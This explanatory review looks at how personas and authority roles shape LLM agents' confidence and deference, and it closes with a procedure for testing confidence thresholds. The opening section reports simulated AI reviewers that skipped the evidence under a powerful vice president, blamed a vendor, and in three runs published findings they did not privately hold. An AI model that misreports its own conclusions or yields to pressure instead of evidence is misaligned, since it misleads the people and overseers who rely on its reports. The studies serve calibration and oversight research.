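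| Reporter | Runs in which the reviewer opened no record | Runs in which the reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president | 26 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
| Lawyer | 9 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Intern | 3 of 120 | 2 of 120 |
| No title | 4 of 120 | 5 of 120 |

Reviewers opened 140 records when the report came from the vice president, 21–23% fewer than the 178 to 182 they opened under each of the other conditions. In all 42 runs without a check, the reviewer finished with the wrong private opinion, and in 37 of them it publicly blamed the vendor. Only two of the 438 runs with at least one check ended that way.

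Reviewers published a finding that contradicted their private opinion in only three of the 480 runs. The vice president's influence therefore came mainly from reviewers that did not look at the evidence, rather than from reviewers that knew the real cause and concealed it. Since the reviewers chose whether to look, some of those that opened nothing may already have been more inclined to believe the report.

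Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor when the vice president did, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning blamed it in eight of 12 runs.

### Title, power and track record

In the prompt, the vice president who made the report controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, and opening a restricted record carried a career risk. Reviewers therefore had a reason to check less even if they did not consider vice presidents more reliable.

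Ma and colleagues separated title from power in a further 48 runs, in which the reporter was either a vice president or an engineer, with or without this control. These are the shares of runs that ended with the wrong public finding:

| Reporter | With power | Without power |
|---|---|---|
| Vice president | 50% | 25% |
| Engineer | 58% | 33% |

Power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 points, while the higher title lowered it by 8. With 12 runs per cell, neither difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.07$ for power). The researchers also chose two of the three models because they had been susceptible in the main experiment, and the third made no errors. Still, the results suggest that much of the vice president's effect came from control over the reviewer rather than from the title.

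In Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, a title also mattered less than other information about the source. The researchers gave three open models with roughly eight to ten billion parameters a question, the model's earlier answer and a disagreeing answer from another agent. They described that agent as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They then measured how far the description moved the model towards the other agent's answer:

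$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

Here $p(X)$ is the probability of the model's earlier answer and $p(Y)$ is the probability of the other agent's answer. A rise of 0.56 in $m$ multiplies the odds of $Y$ over $X$ by $e^{0.56}$, or about 1.75. The table gives these multipliers.

| Model | Professor instead of ordinary person | Strong record instead of poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1 | 1.8 |
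| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.2 | 6.7 |

Track record had a larger effect than title in every model, although title also had a considerable effect on Gemma. An agent described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. The record was only a phrase in the prompt, so the models were responding to a claim of reliability they could not check. A stated confidence of 90% is also a claim of this kind, but the experiment did not compare the two.

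Different kinds of authority may also have different effects. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, paired an agent called "General Public" with one of nine authority roles. The two agents spent 12 turns discussing which of two texts was better. The roles came from a psychological theory that distinguishes authority based on formal position (judge, foreman, management), personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) and expertise (specialist, expert, attorney).

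The researchers measured how often the General Public agent's choice matched the authority's initial choice. The following averages, calculated from their results for the individual roles, show how many percentage points this agreement rose between turns 1 and 4:

| Model and set of texts | Formal position | Personal respect | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | +1.6 | +8.4 | +7.9 |
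| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | +10.0 | +18.3 | +14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | +10.4 | +11.7 | +10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | +10.6 | +9.4 | +8.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that formal position has the least influence in both models. Their results support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, where formal position had as much influence as expertise on one set of texts and more on the other. Agreement in DeepSeek R1 was often close to 100%, so there was little room for differences between roles.

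Agents with an authority label appeared influential partly because they were less likely to go along with the first speaker, and the General Public agent then moved towards them. The researchers took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second agent's label. GPT-4o's initial choices for the two agents matched on 91% of the FairEval examples with the original label, 65% when the second agent was labelled an expert, and 54% when it was labelled a judge.

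### A manager's own confidence

None of these experiments measured how confident a model is when it plays a manager. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol played the vice president, but the researchers fixed its conclusion and studied the reviewers. Choi and colleagues included foreman and management roles, but recorded which text models preferred in those roles, not how confident they were.

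The two studies suggest how a more confident manager could cause problems. If a manager role raised stated confidence without improving the answers, the manager's mistakes would come with higher confidence scores. If reviewers also checked a manager's claims less often, they would miss more of those mistakes. But an agent can hold its position without stating a higher percentage, and a reviewer may avoid checking because of the cost of checking. To test whether the role itself changes confidence, a study would have to ask the same model for answers and confidence scores as a manager and as an intern, with the same power over other agents in both roles.

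### Confidence during discussion

An agent's initial confidence affects how easily others change its opinion. Savcisens and colleagues placed 48 agents in a network and let each see a summary of its neighbours' opinions and roles for ten rounds. Agents that started less confident shifted more probability between the options in each round. But among agents that began above 95% confidence, those in groups with specialist models moved about 16 times as far as those in groups of identical general models, which hardly moved. One likely reason is that agents in mixed groups met more disagreement.

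Assigning random roles to the general model made opinions swing back and forth more but had no statistically significant effect on how much agreement grew. Such an effect would have been hard to detect because 65% of these groups were unanimous from the start.

Discussion can also raise confidence most when the group is wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied group discussions of medical, financial, coding and other tasks. Stated confidence rose by 10.49 points in runs that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.54 points in runs that ended with a right one, so any lead in confidence that right runs had over wrong ones shrank by about 5 points. Scores read only after the discussion are therefore a weaker guide to which answers to check.

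A possible reason, according to the same study, is that agents settle on an answer too early. They did so in 71% of failed discussions but only 20% of successful ones, while reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%. If agents treat agreement as evidence, early agreement on a mistake would make them surer of it. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures, and increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce them.

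Batra and colleagues tested how well agreement after a discussion indicates a correct answer. Three copies of a model debated each question, while in a control condition the copies reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. After three rounds of debate, the majority vote was more accurate than the initial vote by about one percentage point in two models, with no clear gain in the third. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control condition.

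To measure how independent the agents still were, the researchers used the correlation $\rho$ between agents in whether they were right:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

If the agents' errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and three agents count as three independent voters. If they are always right or wrong together, $\rho$ is 1 and they count as one. After 12 rounds of debate on questions where they initially disagreed, three agents counted as only 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control condition.

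Adding up three agents' confidence scores after a debate can count nearly the same opinion three times. If each agent states 90%, the total is 270, but their agreement may provide hardly more evidence than a single answer. Answer consistency has the same weakness if the system measures it across agents that have read one another's messages. In groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, the original majority prevailed in 73–83% of cases, whether or not it was right.

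Debates can reveal overconfidence without an answer key, because only one side can win and the two sides' chances should add up to 100%. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had models argue assigned sides of a motion and estimate their chance of winning before the debate and after each round. Their estimates should have averaged 50%, but they averaged 72.9% before the debate and about 83% by the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more.

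Confidence also rose when models debated identical copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. It still rose, from 50.0% to 57.1%, when the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. A difference in ability cannot explain these increases. An assigned side is a kind of role, and arguing for it may be enough to make a model more confident that it will win. But the experiment measured confidence in winning a debate, not in a factual answer, and it did not compare experts with novices.

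### Irrelevant personas in agent tasks

A persona can also make an agent worse at its work. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) gave agents demographic personas irrelevant to their tasks, which included strategic reasoning, planning and technical operations. Performance fell by up to 26.2%, but this maximum overstates the typical effect, as do the results for the worst names and colours in *Principled Personas*.

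Personas may do more harm in tasks with many steps than on exam questions, because small losses in accuracy compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten independent steps without a mistake 60% of the time. If a persona lowers its success on each step to 92%, it completes all ten only 43% of the time. If the agent still reports 80% confidence in the finished task, its overconfidence grows from 20 points to 37, and a lead agent that assigns work by stated confidence would be just as likely to choose it.

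## Confidence thresholds and recalibration for agents with roles

Many agents act on their own when their stated confidence passes a threshold and otherwise ask a person. If a role raises an agent's stated confidence without improving its answers, the agent acts more often and makes more mistakes at the same threshold. The developer can adjust the threshold or the confidence scores, but needs graded answers from that role to know how large the adjustment should be.

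### A worked example with a threshold of 80%

A hypothetical agent handles 1,000 tasks. It acts when its confidence is at least 80% and otherwise asks a human. The table sorts the tasks by the confidence score the agent gives without a persona.

| Score without a persona | Tasks | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 65–79 | 300 | 114 | 38% |
| Below 65 | 300 | 180 | 60% |

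An expert persona then adds 15 points to every score without changing the answers. Every task that used to score 65 or more now scores at least 80, so the agent acts on 700 tasks and gets 154 of them wrong (22%).

An 80% threshold makes sense when a mistake loses four times as much as a correct action gains, because expected gains and losses then balance at 80% confidence. If a correct action gains one unit and asking a human counts as zero, the agent gains 360 − 4 × 40 = 200 units without the persona and loses 70 with it (546 − 4 × 154 = −70). Acting more often could still be worthwhile if mistakes did little harm.

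If the persona adds exactly 15 points to every task's score, raising the threshold from 80 to 95 restores the original 400 tasks. This correction fails for stricter thresholds because scores are capped at 100. If the agent may delete files only at an old score of 90 or more, the equivalent threshold would be 105. The highest available threshold, 100, would allow deletion on every task with an old score of 85 or more. If the persona added 25 points, even the threshold of 80 would have to rise to 105.

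Models' tendency to state round numbers causes a similar problem below the cap. In Dai and Wang's test, GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of exactly 95 on 42% of the questions and got 85% of those right. Raising the threshold from 95 to 96 would switch that entire 42% from accepted to rejected.

Raising the threshold also fails if the persona changes the slope relating old scores to new ones. Suppose an old score of 65 still becomes 80, but each further point adds only half a point under the expert persona. The agent again acts on 700 tasks, so the developer may assume a constant shift and raise the threshold to 95. But an old score of 80 is now 87.5, and only tasks with an old score of 95 or more pass. The agent would ask about most of the 400 tasks it used to handle.

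The shift can also differ between kinds of task. If the persona adds 30 points to half the tasks at every score level and nothing to the rest, the average shift is still 15. With a threshold of 95, the agent acts on 350 tasks from the first half alone and gets 77 of them wrong, nearly twice the original 40 errors.

### A calibration curve for each role

A calibration curve gives the share of right answers at each confidence score. The developer fits the curve to a graded sample of answers the agent gave in its role. The software then compares the curve's value, instead of the raw score, with the threshold. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. It can correct a constant shift or a changed slope, but it cannot separate answers that all score 100.

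Recalibrating each role with its own curve can change the order of answers from different roles, though answers within a role keep their order apart from ties. If an expert agent is right 64% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and a novice agent is right 90% of the time at the same stated confidence, separate curves rank the novice's answer first. This matters when software weights votes by confidence.

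Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, measured how recalibration affects an agent with a fixed confidence threshold. Three models answered questions that required combining several facts. The agent gave its answer if its confidence was at least 70%. Otherwise, it could look up more evidence up to three times, and it gave no answer if its confidence was still below 70%. Chhikara recorded every model's answers and confidence scores in advance, then applied the same rule to the raw scores and to scores corrected by isotonic regression.

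| Model | Questions answered, raw | Questions answered, corrected | Accuracy when answering, raw | Accuracy when answering, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 99.9% | 43.8% | 35.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8% | 87.7% | 56.8% | 76.1% |

With raw scores, a nominal 70% corresponded to an actual accuracy of 36% for Mistral. Correcting the scores more than doubled Mistral's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, but the share of all questions it answered correctly stayed at 35.7%, and its average number of lookups rose from 0.12 to 2.56. For Qwen, the correction raised the share of all questions answered correctly by 10.7 points.

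The corrected threshold did not always produce the intended accuracy. On MuSiQue, the harder of the two datasets, Mistral answered only 7.3% of the questions after correction and got 45.5% of those right. Chhikara had fitted one curve per model to pooled answers from both datasets, all given before any lookup. Those curves reduced the ECE before lookups from 25.5–44.2 points to 2.0–2.5. After three lookups, they increased it for all three models, with Mistral's rising from 15.4 to 23.0.

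This experiment shows that a recalibration curve can fail when the prompt changes, even if the model and questions stay the same. It did not compare roles, because every prompt called the model "a careful answerer". But adding a role also changes the prompt, so a curve fitted without the role may fail for the same reason.

### Confidence rated outside the persona

Another remedy is to let the expert persona answer and then ask for the confidence score in a new conversation without the persona. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' prompts for user-attributed answers offer a template. If the ratings no longer depended on the role, one threshold could serve every role. (AFCE would not work here because it gives only one estimate for ten questions.)

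The weakness of this approach is that models are poor at judging answers they are given. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models with seven to nine billion parameters either a correct answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the models' confidence was only 5.6 points higher for the correct answer. They were more confident in the wrong answer in 22% of pairs and equally confident in both answers in 46%.

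The phrasing of the answer also affected the rating. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, the standard form of a correct answer received 11.4 points more confidence than another accepted form. An expert persona that leads to more conventional phrasing could therefore raise the rating, even if the model giving the rating never sees the persona.

Self-checking has produced mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a second check by the same model may or may not help, depending on the task, model, prompt and comparison baseline. None of these experiments had the model answer as an expert or a novice. A developer who has the model rate its confidence without the persona still has to grade answers from each role to see whether the threshold holds.

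### Cautious and confident prompts combined

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, deliberately vary the model's caution by asking each question five times, with instructions that range from very cautious to very confident. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the wording of these prompts. The cautious prompt warns against giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and the confident one warns against giving a right answer with low confidence. The very cautious version also tells the model to report low confidence for almost every answer, and the very confident version tells it to report high confidence.

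The method combines the five results as

$$c = \mu \cdot \kappa_{\text{ans}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the five scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose the scores are 50, 70, 85, 90 and 95 and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 78, the standard deviation is 16.3, and the combined score is 52.

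An expert persona that added 15 points to each score, up to the cap, would give 65, 85, 100, 100 and 100, for a combined score of 62. The method would therefore reduce the persona's effect from 15 points to about 11. The combined score can never exceed the mean, so the formula suits overconfident models and could make an underconfident model more underconfident. The old threshold of 80 would need resetting for either kind of model.

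In tests on seven datasets, the method reduced GPT-3.5's average ECE from 41.8 to 20.7 points. It also raised GPT-4's average AUROC from 65.5% to 81.1% when the models reasoned step by step. However, without step-by-step reasoning, it worsened Llama 3's ECE on business ethics from 15.0 to 26.5.

Much of the benefit comes from asking the model five times. On five datasets with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 56.4% with a single prompt, 73.0% when the researchers repeated the same prompt five times and combined the results, and 75.4% with the five different prompts. Varying the prompts helped Llama 3 more, raising its AUROC from 65.2% with repeated prompts to 74.5%. These models are several generations old, and the study assigned no roles.

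### Agreement among repeated answers

A persona that only inflates the numbers leaves answer consistency unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues compared consistency with stated confidence using a decomposition of the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between answers with different scores, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

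On 842 questions, stated confidence had a lower ECE after recalibration (3.3 points) than agreement among ten sampled answers (6.8 points). But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 compared with 0.032) and a lower Brier score (0.147 compared with 0.171). Stated confidence was well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, stated confidence never exceeded 50% after recalibration, so an agent that asks a human whenever its confidence is below 80% would have asked about every task.

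Before recalibration, by contrast, the same agent would have acted on at least 87% of the tasks, because the models, all of them small, stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses when asked for a number from 0 to 100. Since repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, a developer might reserve it for tasks where confidence is near the threshold.

### Screening out uninformative scores

Some scores contain so little information that no correction will help. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted a check from clinical psychology, where questionnaires include scales that detect careless or distorted answering. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After nearly every answer, the model chose to keep or withdraw it and to bet or not bet that it was right. Cacioli calculated six indices:

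| Index | Meaning | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers kept | 0.95 or more |
| K | Share of wrong answers bet on | No fixed limit |
| F | Share withdrawn on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs | 0.50 or more |
| Fp | Share of right answers withdrawn | 0.50 or more |
| RBS | Share of right answers withdrawn minus share of wrong answers withdrawn | Above 0 |
| TRIN | Share of responses that are the model's more common choice | No fixed limit |

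DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed. In the other 16 models, the decision to keep an answer had an average correlation of 0.18 with correctness, which is informative but weak.

An "invalid" result can still be informative. DeepSeek-R1's withdrawals predicted correctness better than any other model's, but in the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.80. The model may have interpreted the options differently from how Cacioli intended. Reversing the signal could make it useful if the pattern held on new questions.

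The screen can also pass scores that are useless or shifted. It passed a simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random, although a separate test of the correlation with correctness would have caught the problem. It would also pass the expert persona in the worked example. If each action counts as a kept answer, the expert keeps 154 of its 334 wrong answers (46%), far below the 95% limit.

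Cacioli did not assign personas, but the results are a reason to screen each role separately. Twelve of the 20 models had profiles that were inconsistent between judging an answer they had given and choosing a strategy before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed Cacioli's screen, yet its percentage confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.79 in Dai and Wang's test on other questions. Passing therefore depends on the prompt and the form of the rating as well as the model.

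### Corrections after a change of prompt, scale or data

Token probabilities are especially sensitive to the surrounding text. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability was 15% after a plain question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A calibration curve fitted in one context did not work in the other, so software that uses token probabilities needs a curve fitted with the role's full prompt in place.

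Stated confidence can be steadier when the prompt is reworded. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini four paraphrases of the same prompt and obtained Brier scores between about 0.33 and 0.35. Results were also consistent across several rating scales. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), eight models judged other models' answers under three wordings of the confidence prompt, and the same recalibration method was best or tied for best under all three. But the share of cases without a usable score ranged from 1.8% to 10.7%, depending on the wording. An agent needs a rule for handling those cases, and the safe rule is to ask a human.

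A steady average also doesn't guarantee that the same tasks pass the threshold. If the developer switches to Dai and Wang's scale from 0 to 20, a threshold of 80 out of 100 becomes 16, but the developer still has to check how often answers rated 16 or more are right.

A correction can work less well on new data even if the prompt stays the same. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on ordinary text and applied it to the same text in capital letters. This reduced the calibration error on the capitalized text from 0.260 to 0.169. A correction fitted on capitalized text reduced it to 0.116, so the first correction achieved 63% of the improvement that the second did.

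A correction can also make calibration worse. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), curves fitted on a set of school mathematics problems improved calibration on a harder set, but curves fitted on the harder set generally worsened it on the easier one. Applying one model's curve to another model helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Transfer of persona effects

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a persona's measured effect carries over to a new model or prompt. They compared prompts that differed in one attribute, such as high or low risk tolerance, and recorded how much the model's preference between answers A and B shifted. The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of models with seven to nine billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a version with further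 training.

Within a pair, the effects were often predictable. The researchers estimated a multiplier for how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then used these multipliers to predict answers to 45 new questions. In six of the seven pairs, the predictions were better than those made with one multiplier for all attributes, though the improvement was modest and statistically significant in only two.

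The multipliers carried over poorly to other models. Multipliers borrowed from another pair, with only their overall strength adjusted, predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. After a change of wording, newly estimated multipliers predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Other changes did less damage. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, the old pattern still improved predictions in four of six pairs.

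Old and new multipliers could also look more similar than they were. Their correlation after rewording was 0.97 to 0.99, but it fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once the researchers removed the multipliers' shared average. A comparable result for confidence would be an expert persona that raises scores by 15 points under both prompts, but on different tasks.

In the base models, a trait inserted into a full personal profile had only 2–10% of the effect it had in a short prompt. A role tested as a one-line instruction may therefore have a different effect inside a long system prompt.

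These experiments measured preferences between two answers, not confidence, so they support retesting confidence corrections only by analogy. They also suggest how much data a retest needs. With eight new questions per attribute, a flexible way of reusing the old pattern usually predicted better than an update, but with 64, the update predicted better in all 12 settings.

### Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

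In some systems, the model decides whether to ask for help, so correcting its confidence score in software doesn't affect the decision. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how confidence language affects that choice. They let a model reason about a question, added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" to the end of its reasoning, and let it continue until it answered or called a tool.

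In 18 experiments with nine open models, adding a sentence of doubt to the model's reasoning raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with adding a sentence of confidence. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Restarting the reasoning without an added sentence changed the rate by a median of 0.3 points.

The changes had little to do with whether the model could answer correctly without the tool. A change counted as appropriate if the model switched to calling the tool on a question it had failed without it, or to answering directly on a question it had got right. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, 2 points more than if they had fallen on random questions. A model that always followed the sentence would score no better than random by construction, which partly explains the low figures for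 the two larger models. But most of the smaller models responded much less strongly to the sentence and still did little better than random.

The researchers wrote the sentences themselves and did not assign personas. But if an expert persona leads a model to write similar sentences in its reasoning, the model could ask for help less often on both easy and hard tasks.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that in four models without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models. When an agent rarely asks for help and states high confidence, both behaviors therefore reflect a tendency to commit to its answers, and neither is strong evidence that those answers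 are right. It is safer for software outside the model to apply the threshold, using a score that the developer has checked against graded answers.

### A test procedure for a new role

1. **Fix the setup.** Record the model version, the full system prompt, the confidence question and the rating scale. Write at least three versions of the role and a neutral role of similar length. Treat a missing score as a reason to ask a human.

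2. **Run the same tasks with and without the role.** Use several hundred tasks from the agent's real work, including many near the threshold, and grade every answer in every condition. Ji and colleagues used paired runs of this kind.

3. **Count what passes the threshold.** For each version of the role, record how many tasks the agent would act on, how many of those it gets wrong, and the AUROC. In the worked example, the rise from 40 errors to 154 would be obvious at this stage, whereas average accuracy would not change at all.

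4. **Reject uninformative scores.** If the AUROC is close to 0.5, or the agent would act on nearly all of its mistakes, recalibration will not help. Use answer consistency if it passes the same test, and otherwise send the tasks to a human.

5. **Choose the threshold on half of the tasks and check it on the other half.** *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) chooses the threshold with the fewest errors in total, counting right answers withheld and wrong answers given equally. In the worked example without the persona, a threshold of 80 withholds 306 right answers and gives 40 wrong ones, a total of 346. A threshold of 65 withholds 120 and gives 154, a total of 274, so the equal count favours the riskier threshold. If wrong answers count four times as much, the totals are 466 and 736, and 80 is the better choice.

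6. **Test later stages of the task.** Repeat the check after the agent has read documents or used tools, because Chhikara's correction worked before any lookups and failed after three.

7. **Repeat the test after any change.** A new model, a reworded role, a different scale or a new source of tasks can each undo the correction. A sample of 100 graded actions estimates an error rate of 10% to within about 6 points either way. That is enough to detect a rise to 22% in most cases, but a smaller rise would need a larger sample.
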